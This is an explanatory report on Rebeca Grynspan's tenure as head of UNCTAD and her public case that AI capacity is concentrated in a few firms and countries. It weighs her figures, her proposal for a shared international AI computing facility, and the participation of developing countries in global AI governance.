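# Rebeca Grynspan's leadership of UNCTAD and her public statements on AI

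## Who is Rebeca Grynspan, and what can the head of UNCTAD do about AI?

Rebeca Grynspan is an economist and former vice president of Costa Rica. Since September 2021 she has been Secretary-General of UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), the UN body in Geneva that researches trade, investment and technology for developing countries, advises them and hosts their negotiations. In that post she has argued that a few firms and countries hold most of what it takes to build artificial intelligence (AI), that most developing countries have no part in making its rules, and that its benefits depend on how widely it spreads. She stepped back from UNCTAD at the end of February 2026 to run for Secretary-General of the United Nations.

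Before UNCTAD, she worked in government and development. In Costa Rica she was deputy finance minister, housing minister and coordinating minister for economic and social affairs, and vice president from 1994 to 1998, according to *Rebeca Grynspan*, a profile from the Ibero-American General Secretariat (SEGIB), which she later ran. In 2006 she became regional director for Latin America and the Caribbean at the UN Development Programme, the UN's main development agency, and in 2010 its Associate Administrator, the second-highest post there. On 1 April 2014 she took over SEGIB, which serves 22 countries in Latin America and the Iberian Peninsula. She was the first woman to lead it, according to her speaker biography for Building Bridges, a Geneva finance conference, and later the first woman to lead UNCTAD.

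The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, confirmed Grynspan's appointment as head of UNCTAD on 11 June 2021. Her first term ran from 12 September 2021 to 11 September 2025, according to the United Nations' *Confirmation of the appointment of the Secretary-General* (2021). In August 2025 the Assembly confirmed her for a second term of two years instead of four. The transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *General Assembly*, gives the end date as 11 September 2027.

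### What the head of UNCTAD can and cannot do

The General Assembly created UNCTAD in 1964 as one of its organs. The UN Secretary-General chooses its head and the Assembly confirms the choice, under rules set out in the United Nations' *Organizational, administrative and other matters*. Member states hold a full conference every four years. Between conferences, the Trade and Development Board oversees the organization, according to UNCTAD's *Trade and Development Board, 73rd session* (2026).

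The United Nations' 2021 job notice for the head of UNCTAD described the work as analysis, helping governments build consensus, and technical assistance. It also listed technology, along with trade, investment and finance, among the things developing countries should be able to use for their own growth, so AI falls within the job.

UNCTAD's main work on AI has been analysis, chiefly in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*. Consensus-building means bringing governments together and helping them agree on a text. At UNCTAD's sixteenth conference, in October 2025, 195 member states adopted the Geneva Consensus, which urges closer cooperation on science and technology, among other things. Two of the technical assistance programmes listed in UNCTAD's *Non-Official Documents* are software systems that governments run themselves, one for processing customs data and one for managing public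 debt. UNCTAD has long experience of getting working software into finance ministries and customs offices, but this is very different from building AI models or the data centres they need.

She can also put a subject on the agenda by speaking about it, well before any government asks for it. The post brings invitations to G20 summits, and ministers and journalists listen to whoever holds it.

Grynspan cannot regulate companies or bind states. UNCTAD does not license AI models, inspect data centres or fine anyone. Even a large UN majority can compel little, as the meeting that confirmed her second term showed. There the Assembly adopted the outcome of a conference on financing for development by 158 votes to 2. Before the vote, the United States representative said that trade language adopted by the Assembly had "no relevance for U.S. trade policy", according to the UN transcript. Israel's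 representative objected to the text's references to technology transfer and insisted that countries share technology only on voluntary and mutually agreed terms. Many of the leading AI companies are American, so a text that nearly every developing country supports may change nothing for those companies or the government that regulates them.

Money is the other constraint. UNCTAD is not a development bank, and an organization of its size can advise a government on AI infrastructure but cannot pay for much of it. Its budget is also shrinking. In a Reuters interview that Asharq Al-Awsat ran as *UNCTAD*, Grynspan said she and her team had proposed cutting 70 posts in the 2026 budget, from a headcount of about 500 including consultants. That would remove roughly one post in seven even as, she said, more countries were asking for help understanding new American tariffs.

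Her authority inside the UN has limits too. Grynspan had rebranded the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development as "UN Trade and Development", and in November 2024 Movses Abelian, a senior official in New York, wrote to her to object. According to *UN* (2024), Kanth's news dispatch from Geneva, he pointed out that UNCTAD is an organ of the General Assembly and part of the UN Secretariat. UNCTAD's website still used the new name in 2026, but the head of UNCTAD works for the member states and within a hierarchy, and does not run an independent agency.

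### The commission that works on data

UNCTAD comes closest to making rules on AI through the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), an intergovernmental body whose member states take the decisions. UNCTAD is the commission's secretariat, so its staff organize the sessions and prepare the papers that delegates discuss. The commission has met since 1992, and UNCTAD had been its secretariat for 24 years by the time of the opening speech in UNCTAD's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 29th session* (April 2026).

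The commission's workload grew in September 2024, when UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and AI. Through it, they asked the commission to take the lead on data governance, run a working group on the subject and report back to the General Assembly. Data governance covers rules about who may collect data, share it or move it across borders, and who profits from it. Developers train AI systems on data, so these rules affect what they can build and on what terms. The commission also follows up on the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on the internet and development that began in the early 2000s.

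This gives Grynspan real but indirect influence. A secretariat can decide which evidence delegates see first, and a well-made background paper often supplies the wording of the final text, though delegates can also ignore the paper. The mandate covers only one ingredient of AI and gives the commission no say over the models themselves. Anything the working group agrees on will go to the Assembly as a recommendation.

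### AI beside grain, debt and tariffs

AI has been one of many concerns in Grynspan's time at UNCTAD, and for most of it not the largest. Her official biography, UNCTAD's *Rebeca Grynspan*, does not mention AI. It focuses on the food and energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, her role at G20 summits and the prizes she has won for negotiation. According to IT-Online, the programme of the October 2025 conference included AI alongside commodities, finance and debt, supply chains and investment.

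Grynspan cites the Black Sea grain deal more than any other achievement. Russia's invasion in February 2022 closed Ukraine's ports, cutting off one of the world's main sources of wheat, maize and sunflower oil. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set up a Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance, and Grynspan led its work. In July 2022, Russia, Ukraine, Türkiye and the UN reached agreements in Istanbul that let grain ships sail again. UNCTAD credits her with a "decisive role" in the talks. Her Building Bridges biography makes the slightly more modest claim that she was one of the principal brokers.

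UNCTAD says the deal allowed the safe export of more than 33 million tons of grain, lowered world food prices by 23% and kept millions of people from going hungry. The tonnage is more certain than the price figure, because world food prices had peaked in March 2022, four months before the signing, and were already falling when the first ship left port. It is hard to say how much of the later decline the deal caused. Russia withdrew in July 2023. Grynspan kept trying to reopen the route, and in 2024 she received a negotiator's award in Doha for the effort.

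Grynspan's account of the negotiations in the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidate Series* (2026) is mostly about persistence. She said the negotiators "had to navigate a lot of noes until we got a yes." She stressed that the UN had worked with regional governments and private companies in ways it never had before, and that it had solved one problem while the war went on. She thinks the approach can work elsewhere, and said in the same conversation that the UN had missed a chance to try something similar in the Strait of Hormuz.

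The grain deal is the best evidence that Grynspan can use the UN's power to convene to achieve a practical result. But the deal needed the consent of every party, and it ended when one of them withdrew. Any agreement on AI that she might broker without enforcement powers would have the same weakness.

### On leave since the end of February 2026

Grynspan's last working day at UNCTAD before she stepped aside to campaign for UN Secretary-General was Friday 27 February 2026, as Arab News' *Costa Rica's Grynspan pledges reform in bid for UN chief job* (2026) reported. The General Assembly had asked candidates who hold posts in the UN system to "consider" suspending their work during the race to avoid conflicts of interest. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency and a rival candidate, treated this as optional and stayed in his job. Grynspan read the request more strictly,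 and in PassBlue's *Grynspan Aims for the High Road in Her UN Secretary-General Race* (2026) she called stepping aside "simply the consistent" decision and said that a signal from the Assembly "should be taken seriously."

Her deputy, Pedro Manuel Moreno of Spain, took over. According to UNCTAD's *Mr. Pedro Manuel Moreno*, Guterres designated him Acting Secretary-General from 1 April to 30 September 2026, which does not cover March. Moreno ran the cabinet at SEGIB from 2014, the year Grynspan arrived there, and became her chief of staff at UNCTAD in September 2021. Because they have worked together for so long, UNCTAD is unlikely to have changed its line on AI under him, and his statements are easy to mistake for hers.

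Grynspan's leave continued past its first end date. On 25 October, UNCTAD opened its World Investment Forum in Doha, where both Grynspan and Moreno spoke. *PM attends opening of World Investment Forum* (Varghese, 2026) identified Moreno as acting secretary-general and Grynspan as secretary-general "on special leave". Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations also listed her as on leave, and its moderator told the audience that she had stepped back from day-to-day functions.

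The label settles her formal position, but perhaps not whether there was an appearance of a conflict of interest. In April, Grynspan told PassBlue that such a conflict could involve, among other things, "visibility through official platforms". The Doha forum was UNCTAD's own event, with more than 5,000 participants, including heads of government and ministers, and she spoke there while the Security Council was still choosing among the candidates. Al-Monitor's *Grynspan leads latest straw poll for UN chief* (2026) later ran a photograph of her on that stage, with a caption that gave her UNCTAD title but didn't mention that she was on leave.

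She has not resigned, and her term at UNCTAD runs until September 2027, so she could return if she loses the contest to succeed Guterres. As of 4 December 2026, the Security Council had not agreed on his successor, according to AsiaOne's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

Grynspan was responsible for what UNCTAD published until the end of February 2026, but a later UNCTAD statement is evidence of her views on AI only if it carries her name. In Doha, Moreno talked about AI as one of the industries that governments now treat as critical, while the remarks by Grynspan that Varghese quoted were about investment and trust. eTrade for all reported that Moreno also spoke for UNCTAD on AI at a 2026 meeting of Asia-Pacific economies in China. UNCTAD's *World Investment Forum 2026* (2026) lists an article on AI and the Global South under 21 August and gives only the organization's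 name.

The speech that opened the April session of the CSTD is the one most likely to be wrongly attributed to Grynspan. It warns that the capacity to build AI sits with "a handful of economies and a handful of firms", which closely matches her own argument. But UNCTAD published it without naming a speaker, and by then she had been on leave for more than a month. Conversely, what she has promised as a candidate since March does not commit UNCTAD or its member states.

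## What does she say is wrong with how AI is developing, and do the figures support her?

### From data to AI

In *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology's informal discussion*, a speech about the Global Digital Compact in early 2024, Grynspan listed AI alongside blockchain and the Internet of Things (everyday objects that send and receive data), but spent more time on data and the companies that hold it. She said five platforms earned more than 70% of the world's advertising revenue, and the biggest firms were using AI to strengthen their control over data at every stage from collection to analysis. Some of her figures were already about AI. She said "less than a handful" of countries accounted for 94% of funding for AI start-ups over five years and for 70% of the top AI researchers. But she presented these figures, along with others on data centres and 5G, as signs of a concentrated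 digital economy.

In her speech to the CSTD's 2024 session, *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, twenty-seventh session*, Grynspan called data "the essential oil" behind most frontier technologies, UNCTAD's name for a group that runs from AI to gene editing and green hydrogen. She forecast that the market for the whole group would grow from $1.5 trillion in 2020 to almost $10 trillion by 2030. In both speeches she said the biggest risk was leaving billions of people in developing countries behind. As evidence, she cited the share of people in low-income countries who used the internet in 2023, but she put it at 27% in one speech and 37% in the other. Either figure supports her point. She also said that using digital technology was not enough, and that businesses in developing countries should be able to produce and add value themselves.

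UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) gave Grynspan an argument about AI itself. She was due to present it in Geneva on 3 April 2025 with Angel González Sanz, who ran UNCTAD's technology branch, according to UN Geneva's *UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) Press Conference* (2025). Two researchers, Wai Kit (Jackie) Si Tou and Antonio Vezzani, prepared the report under his supervision, and UNCTAD also credits Grynspan's office with contributions and comments. The figures are therefore staff research that she adopted, though she signed the foreword.

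In the foreword she wrote that AI could speed up development but could worsen inequality if it spreads unevenly and without ethical oversight. She added that growth from new technology has never guaranteed a fair distribution of income. She called for international cooperation to "shift the focus from technology to people". UNCTAD explains in the overview that this means AI should complement workers instead of displacing them, countries and firms should share the benefits fairly with workers, and countries should write the rules together.

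She made the phrase her main message at the launch. UNCTAD's press release, *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025), paired it with the figures that she and UNCTAD have used since: a $4.8 trillion market, 100 firms, 40% of jobs, and 118 countries missing from the main talks on AI governance. The report had more readers in its first 24 hours than UNCTAD's previous flagship had ever had, according to the opening speech in UNCTAD's *Comisión de Ciencia y Tecnología para el Desarrollo, 28º período de sesiones*, given the following week.

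Grynspan has made this case mostly in speeches and interviews, and op-eds on AI under her name are hard to find. The closest is *How developing countries can make the most of AI*, in which Shamika Sirimanne and Tesfachew recommend investing in basic capabilities and adapting AI to local conditions instead of imitating rich countries. Sirimanne launched work on the 2025 report as a division director and signed the op-ed as senior adviser to the head of UNCTAD. The op-ed shows how people around Grynspan were thinking, but the views are the writers' own.

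### How the argument runs

In October 2025, Grynspan gave ministers a short version of her argument (*UNCTAD16 ministerial roundtable*, 2025). Most of the evidence for it comes from the 2025 report.

The problem starts with how much money, computing power, energy and skilled labour it takes to build advanced AI. UNCTAD reports that the cost of training a leading model has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost rises about 80-fold in five years. More than half of the development cost goes on hardware.

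Few countries can pay for AI development. The United States had $67 billion of private AI investment in 2023, 70% of the world total. China came second with $7.8 billion and India tenth with $1.4 billion, and UNCTAD found no other developing country with a significant amount. The United States also had about a third of the world's top 500 supercomputers and more than half of their combined performance. China had 80 of the machines, but their combined performance was less than a tenth of that of the American ones. The top 500 ranking is a weak guide to AI capacity because entry is voluntary and it omits many of the private data centres where companies train their models.

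About half of the world's top-tier AI researchers come from China, compared with 18% from the United States and 12% from Europe. These figures count researchers by where they come from, and many of them work in another country.

Grynspan concludes that the gains from AI will go to a few unless the technology spreads. According to UNCTAD, this is partly because the leading firms can buy promising rivals, and because each new user supplies data that improves the product and draws in more users. UNCTAD adds that labour-saving machines could take away the advantage many developing countries have in low wages and reverse some of the progress of recent decades.

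In October she said that AI's promise "becomes progress only through real diffusion of the technologies", meaning their spread from the firms that invent them to ordinary users. She gave three examples of where this has not happened: a farmer who could use AI climate forecasts but has no connection, a small manufacturer that wants to compete but cannot get affordable technology, and a hospital that could diagnose patients better but needs infrastructure first.

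She does not expect AI's benefits to spread by themselves. "There is no way that trickle down will make the trick," she said in GZERO Media's *Inclusion by design*, an interview at a 2025 summit in Abu Dhabi. She linked the problem to debt, pointing out that 3.4 billion people live in countries that spend more on debt service than on health or education. Those governments have little left for broadband, let alone data centres.

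### Do the numbers hold up?

UNCTAD expects the AI market to grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033, which is about 25-fold, or 38% a year. The market reports that UNCTAD used for its 17 frontier technologies covered different years, so its staff took the growth rate in each one and applied it from 2023 to 2033. For AI, that rate came from one commercial market research firm, Facts & Factors, which UNCTAD names in an annex.

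Other firms expect less. MarketsandMarkets' *Artificial Intelligence Market Growth Accelerates with Expansion of Machine Learning* puts the market at $372 billion in 2025, close to the $361 billion implied by UNCTAD's growth rate. But it forecasts growth of about 31% a year, to $2.4 trillion in 2032, compared with about $3.5 trillion on UNCTAD's path. The definition of the market makes an even bigger difference. ABI Research (2024) counted only AI software and estimated $35 billion for 2023, less than a fifth of UNCTAD's starting point. UNCTAD was still using its original forecast in April 2026, after Grynspan had stepped back. Large, fast growth is a safe prediction, but UNCTAD's exact figure deserves little weight.

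Grynspan also told the ministers that this growth would add "trillions to world GDP", but that does not follow from the forecast. The forecast counts sales revenue, while GDP counts value added, which excludes what firms buy from one another. If a chipmaker sells to a cloud company and the cloud company sells to an app developer, the price of the chip can be counted in revenue several times. Some spending on AI will also replace spending on other things. AI may well add trillions to GDP by making people more productive, but a sales forecast is not evidence of that. UNCTAD makes the same mistake when it compares the 2033 market with the size of Germany's economy.

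The claim about 100 companies is accurate but covers much more than AI. It comes from a European Commission survey of corporate research and development (R&D) in 2022, which found that 100 companies made about 40% of the world's business investment in R&D. Software and computer services accounted for 24% of what those companies spent, pharmaceuticals for 23% and cars for 17%. The software firms in the group therefore made about a tenth of the world's business R&D investment. That is only a rough guide to AI's share, because those firms also work on many other things, and drug companies and carmakers do some AI research too. UNCTAD's *AI market projected to hit $4.8 trillion by 2033*, a web story about the report, wrongly gave the figure as 40% of "global AI research and development". Grynspan described it correctly in October, but her speech was about AI, so listeners could easily make the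 same mistake. The 70% American share of private AI investment is much better evidence for her point.

Accounts also differ on where the 100 companies are. In its press release UNCTAD wrote "mainly in the US and China", while Grynspan said "mostly in developed countries". Both are right, since American companies did 49% of the group's spending, Chinese companies 13%, German 12% and Japanese 8%. But her wording suggests a divide between rich and poor countries, while the press release suggests that the US and China are ahead of everyone else, including Europe and Japan. China's share was only 2% in 2012, so a developing country can break into the group, though no other has.

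Her comparison of companies with Africa is the weakest of the figures. Some companies, she said, have a market value of over $3 trillion, "more than the entire GDP of Africa". At the end of 2024 this was true of Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft. But market value is the price of all a company's shares on a given day, and it reflects profits that investors expect over many years, while GDP is the value of what a continent produces in a single year. Apple's annual sales come to a few hundred billion dollars, far below Africa's output. UNCTAD concedes in a footnote to the report that the comparison is "for illustrative purposes only", a warning that neither the press release nor the speech includes. The wording also became stronger, from "close to" Africa's GDP in the report to "rivalling" it in the press release and "more than" it in Grynspan's speech.

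The 40% figure refers to jobs that AI could affect, for better or worse, not jobs that people will lose. UNCTAD based it on work by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In advanced economies, AI could automate 33% of jobs and help workers do more in another 27%. In low-income economies, the shares are 18% and 8%. For generative AI alone, the kind that produces text and images, UNCTAD gives far lower estimates of automation, at 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries and 0.4% in low-income ones.

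Newer estimates from the World Bank's *La IA ofrece ayuda vital a las economías en desarrollo* (2026) fall in between, with generative AI putting 14.2% of jobs at risk of automation in high-income countries and 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones. The share of jobs at risk in rich countries is 5.5%, 14.2% or 33%, depending on the definition, but all three estimates put it higher than in poor countries. The World Bank also found that generative AI could make workers significantly more productive in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7% in rich countries. If that is right, Grynspan's argument overstates the threat of automation within developing countries and understates what they would lose if AI doesn't reach them.

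### If AI gets cheap, does it matter who builds it?

Even if a few firms and countries keep building nearly all advanced AI, everyone else may be able to use it. Training the newest model costs more every year, but the price of any given level of capability is falling fast. Developers also publish capable open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download for free and run on their own hardware. Few countries make mobile phones, yet people use them almost everywhere, and AI could spread the same way.

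The World Bank shares much of this view. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026) that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. Gill recommends small, cheap tools that people adapt to local conditions, and the Bank considers it wasteful for countries to try to copy advanced AI before the basics are in place. It also finds that AI is spreading faster than electricity or the internet did. UNCTAD conceded part of this in 2025, when it wrote that small firms in developing countries were unlikely to build models from scratch and could adapt existing ones. UNCTAD's case studies include tools for controlling crop pests and a portable X-ray machine that uses AI.

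Of Grynspan's own examples, cheap models help the small manufacturer, whose problem is price, but do nothing for the farmer without a connection or the hospital without infrastructure. None of the three needs a supercomputer, though, and the R&D spending of 100 companies has little to do with why the farmer is offline. Grynspan can use her figures on concentration to explain who will own the AI industry, but she needs figures on electricity, internet access and skills to explain who gets to use AI.

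The figures on access support her. In her April 2025 speech to the CSTD, she said that "divides pile up on divides", because AI depends on data, data on digital networks, and those networks on electricity. According to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), 2.2 billion people are still offline, and less than 1% of ChatGPT usage comes from low-income countries. Those countries have somewhat less than a tenth of the world's people, so their usage per person is roughly a tenth of the world average or lower. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two thirds lack secure internet access.

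The usage figure covers only one product, so it misses anyone who uses a Chinese app or a downloaded model. Its "low-income" category also leaves out India, Brazil, Indonesia and most other large developing countries, which the World Bank classes as middle-income. The figure is therefore strong evidence about the poorest countries, but very little evidence about most of the people Grynspan means by the developing world.

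Skills are harder to measure. UNCTAD found that most studies of AI and productivity cover early adopters in developed countries, and that the gains vary widely with a firm's ability to use the technology. Nobody yet knows whether an ordinary company in Kenya or Peru would gain as much. One reason for doubt, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), is that countries have to adapt imported AI tools to local languages and institutions. That takes trained people, and lower prices alone don't provide them. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva said in August that the risk of falling behind on AI was "most profound" in developing economies, and that countries in the AI supply chain were among the first to benefit, according to Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026).

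Cheap models weaken Grynspan's argument about bargaining power more than any other part of her case. A health ministry that can download a good model does not have to accept whatever price an American company asks. But it still needs hardware and engineers to run the model, and the developer may not publish the next one. The World Bank warns countries against "deepening dependence on any single supplier".

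How much this matters depends on what Grynspan wants for developing countries. If prices keep falling, people there could get most of the practical benefit of AI, such as forecasts for farmers once they are connected, while shareholders in a few countries take nearly all the profit. That would still fall short of what she asked for in 2024, when she said developing countries should produce and add value as well as consume.

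## What does she propose, and how would developing countries get a say in the rules?

Grynspan set out her proposals on AI most fully in a short speech to ministers at UNCTAD's sixteenth conference, in Geneva on 21 October 2025. She said that each country should have a working plan for AI, and that countries should work together to agree on rules for data, make sure developing countries have a voice in setting standards, and share computing infrastructure. Most of the detail is in UNCTAD's 2025 report, whose fifth chapter, *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI*, covers international cooperation.

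### Plans at home

Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Grynspan wants these strategies to cover infrastructure, data and skills, and to be "concrete roadmaps" tied to a country's development priorities. Most of UNCTAD's examples of a good start are digital systems rather than AI projects. Togo used a digital payment platform during the pandemic to get social assistance to about 450,000 people within a week, and India gave more than a billion people a digital identity. Systems like these give a government the networks, records and trained staff that AI services need.

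Writing an AI strategy costs far less than building the infrastructure to carry it out. Tomas Lamanauskas of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, told the same meeting that Africa had less than 1% of the world's data capacity. Closing the infrastructure gap by 2030 would take $2.6 trillion of investment, according to UNCTAD's *From divides to dialogue* (2025), which is close to what the continent produces in a year. Ghana's trade minister, Elizabeth Ofosu-Adjare, described a ten-year AI strategy and a programme to train a million coders. A government can run a training programme largely on its own, but few African governments could pay their share of the $2.6 trillion. The number of countries with a strategy is therefore a poor guide to how many will be able to use AI.

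### Data, standards and disclosure

Grynspan asked for international data frameworks that promote accountability and "interoperability". Interoperability, a much smaller request than a single world law, means that countries keep their own laws but make them compatible enough for data to move between them.

Her call for developing countries to have a voice in standards is hard to meet. Technical standards are engineers' agreements on how to test, measure or describe a system, and regulators and large buyers then refer to them. The main international standards bodies had published 117 on AI by June 2024, up from 3 in 2018, according to the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The bodies did not share definitions of words such as "fairness" and "safety". Engineers write standards in committees over several years, and somebody has to pay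 for their time, so a country with few AI engineers can end up sending nobody even if it has a formal right to take part.

The proposals in the 2025 report would require more of companies than those in Grynspan's speech. UNCTAD wants firms that run large AI systems to assess the systems' effects on jobs, human rights and the environment, before and after release, and to publish how the systems work. Auditors would check the results. Reporting would start as voluntary, with certificates for companies that comply, and become mandatory once governments agreed on standards. Companies that broke the rules could face fines or limits on where they could deploy their systems. The proposal is modelled on the environmental and social reporting that many stock exchanges already require. UNCTAD (2025) repeated the idea in a policy brief that June.

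Enforcement is the weak point because, as UNCTAD notes, technology companies have less reason to cooperate with small countries than with large markets. A company loses few customers if a small country restricts its AI system, but people there can no longer use it. Disclosure rules would work better if many countries adopted the same ones, and UNCTAD suggests using existing UN forums to agree on them.

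UNCTAD also recommends linking scattered collections of open data and open-source software, and creating a centre that gives countries technical help with AI, as the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network does for climate technology. Developing countries could also add AI to their trade agreements and bargain jointly with cloud companies. Joint bargaining may be the most practical idea in the chapter. Ten governments buying together should get better terms than one from Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, which control over two thirds of the global cloud market, and they wouldn't have to wait for a new UN institution.

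### How the shared facility would work

Few countries can afford the hardware for advanced AI on their own, so UNCTAD proposes that they pool their resources and expertise. The computers would be in several centres in different countries, connected by fast networks and subject to common security rules. Governments, businesses, universities and civil society groups could use them. A plant scientist in Zambia, for example, might apply for time on computers in another country and, from her university, train a model to recognise crop disease.

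The comparison is with CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the border between France and Switzerland. Its member states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone, including the Large Hadron Collider, and researchers from around the world use them. "Maybe we cannot reproduce the infrastructure needed for AI in every country," Grynspan said, but countries could share some of it. AI infrastructure is easier to share in one way, because computers can be spread across many sites, unlike a collider. She called the facility "global" but also talked about sharing infrastructure "for the regions", so it is unclear whether she wants one network or several.

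Much else is undecided, including the cost, which UNCTAD does not estimate. CERN spends somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs a year. The same budget for an AI facility would have equaled about 2% of private investment in American AI in 2023. Members would also have to keep paying for new machines, because AI chips become outdated within a few years, whereas CERN's collider has been running since 2008.

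UNCTAD hasn't said where the centres would be or who would run them. At CERN, richer members pay more but every member state has one vote. That arrangement is easier to accept among a couple of dozen mostly European countries than among nearly 200 with very different incomes. But if the countries that pay most had most of the votes, developing countries would have little say in a facility meant for them. Somebody would also have to decide whose work comes first when there isn't enough computing time for everyone.

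The centres would also need graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. Nvidia had 90% of the market for them in the third quarter of 2024, and the United States uses export controls to limit which countries can buy the most advanced ones. A facility open to researchers from every UN member state would include people from countries under those controls, so the US government would have a say in where the centres were and who could use them, even if it never joined.

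### Is CERN the right model?

CERN does basic research, so it could publish the discovery of the Higgs boson without any member state losing a commercial or military advantage. AI computing makes money and has military uses. The countries and companies that have the most of it would be paying to help their competitors, and it is hard to see why they would agree.

The best reply is that European governments founded CERN in 1954, nine years after Hiroshima, when few sciences had more strategic importance than nuclear physics. They could cooperate because they kept weapons work out of the laboratory and agreed to publish the results. An AI facility could similarly leave the most advanced models to others and work on problems that companies neglect, such as local crop diseases or languages with few speakers. UNCTAD suggests that CGIAR, an international partnership for agricultural research, could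 use AI in this way. Nobody would have to give up a strategic asset, and older chips would often be good enough.

I think this reply succeeds, but only for a modest facility, and UNCTAD hopes for more.

It also calls for the facility to support "cutting-edge research" and counterbalance the power of the technology giants. Those goals would take far more money and the newest chips. For modest projects, renting may be cheaper than building. In *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, Guterres listed computing credits, or prepaid time on existing machines, among the ways to narrow the AI divide. Credits could reach that plant scientist sooner, though the cloud companies would still own the computers.

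### Where the figure of 118 countries comes from

Grynspan told the ministers that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, were absent from major global discussions on AI governance. The figure comes from a chart by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts formed in 2023. They took seven international initiatives from outside the UN and counted how many each country had joined:

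- the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit (2023)
- the ministerial declaration from the second summit, in Seoul (2024)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)

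Only the seven G7 members had joined all of them, and 118 countries had joined none. Those 118 were 48 of the 54 African countries, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. None were in the group made up of Western Europe and its allies. Costa Rica, as an OECD member, is not among the 118.

"Absent" therefore means that a government had not endorsed any of these texts or joined the drafting group, though it may still have taken part in other international discussions of AI. The experts left out regional agreements and the UN's own work, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. They also counted some initiatives that most countries could not join, such as a statement by G7 ministers.

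The wording became looser as others repeated the figure. The experts wrote that the 118 countries were "parties to none" of the seven, and UNCTAD used similar wording in the 2025 report. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* described them as "missing altogether", and Grynspan said they were absent from the discussions. Her broader point still holds, because a small group of mostly rich countries did write the early texts. UNCTAD's own meeting had a similar imbalance. Of the six governments on the panels that followed Grynspan's speech, five belong to the OECD or the G20, so only Ghana could have been one of the 118.

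### Does a seat at the table give influence?

Nine months later, far more countries took part in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The UN has 193 member states, so about 30 did not send delegations. Even if all of those were among the 118, at least about 88 of that group must have attended, so Grynspan's statement no longer accurately describes who takes part.

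Attendance gave those countries little direct power, because the Dialogue took no decisions that they could block or amend. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* explains that the General Assembly set up the Dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share experience, and gave it no power to make rules. Ministers took turns making national statements, and the co-chairs wrote a summary.

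Wider attendance seems to have affected the subject matter. The Bletchley and Seoul texts were mainly about the risks of advanced AI, while the co-chairs' summary in Geneva featured the AI divide prominently. CADE reports that the summary called for more investment in computing power, data and skills. It also stressed that developing countries should be able to build and govern AI as well as use it, which is very close to Grynspan's argument. Setting the agenda gives developing countries real but limited influence, and their next chance to do so is in New York in May 2027.

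As part of the Dialogue, UN agencies also launched an expanded online catalogue of their AI projects, with a page listing training and fellowships. The catalogue covers part of what UNCTAD wanted from a technical assistance centre, but it also showed how scattered the UN's AI work is. Only 87 of the projects involved more than one UN body, and tools and research papers far outnumbered training programmes.

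The other new institution is a scientific panel of 40 independent experts, which Guterres called the world's "early-warning system" on AI. The panel could be especially useful to governments that cannot afford their own AI specialists and otherwise depend on what companies tell them. But companies do most of the leading research and, according to UNCTAD, keep much of it unpublished. The quality of the panel's assessments will be limited by its access to that work, which is a good reason to take UNCTAD's disclosure proposal seriously.

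### What governments did with her proposals

Governments adopted the Geneva Consensus two days after Grynspan's speech, and it mentions AI only as one of several emerging technologies. In UNCTAD's *El Consenso de Ginebra* (2026), the Spanish version of the text, member states agreed that these technologies should not deepen existing divides and biases, and asked UNCTAD to keep helping developing countries develop and use them safely. They also described data as a strategic resource and welcomed the CSTD's working group on data governance. The shorter political declaration they adopted alongside it, UNCTAD's *The Geneva Consensus for a just and sustainable economic order* (2025), does not mention AI.

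Neither document mentions the shared facility. UNCTAD's *Report of the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development* (2026), the official account of the AI meeting, shows Grynspan as the only speaker who raised it and records no offer of money or a site. UNCTAD's speech to the CSTD in April 2026 didn't mention the facility either, so it remains a proposal without a budget or a host.

Although the wording on AI was cautious, Japan and Canada entered reservations on the paragraph that asks UNCTAD to help developing countries with the digital economy, including the challenges of AI. Japan objected to a late addition about international agreements. Canada found the paragraph unclear and insisted that countries should transfer technology only voluntarily and on mutually agreed terms. Argentina dissociated itself from the outcome documents altogether, saying they went beyond UNCTAD's mandate.

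Money was the more immediate problem. Under the Consensus, UNCTAD is to work within its existing resources. At the closing session, Grynspan said that the UN was planning cuts of 20% and that she intended to bring any requests for more money to member states in the 2028 budget. Global Policy Forum's *UNCTAD 16 conference in Geneva* likewise said that a severe funding crisis across the UN made this a difficult time to set UNCTAD's tasks for the next four years.

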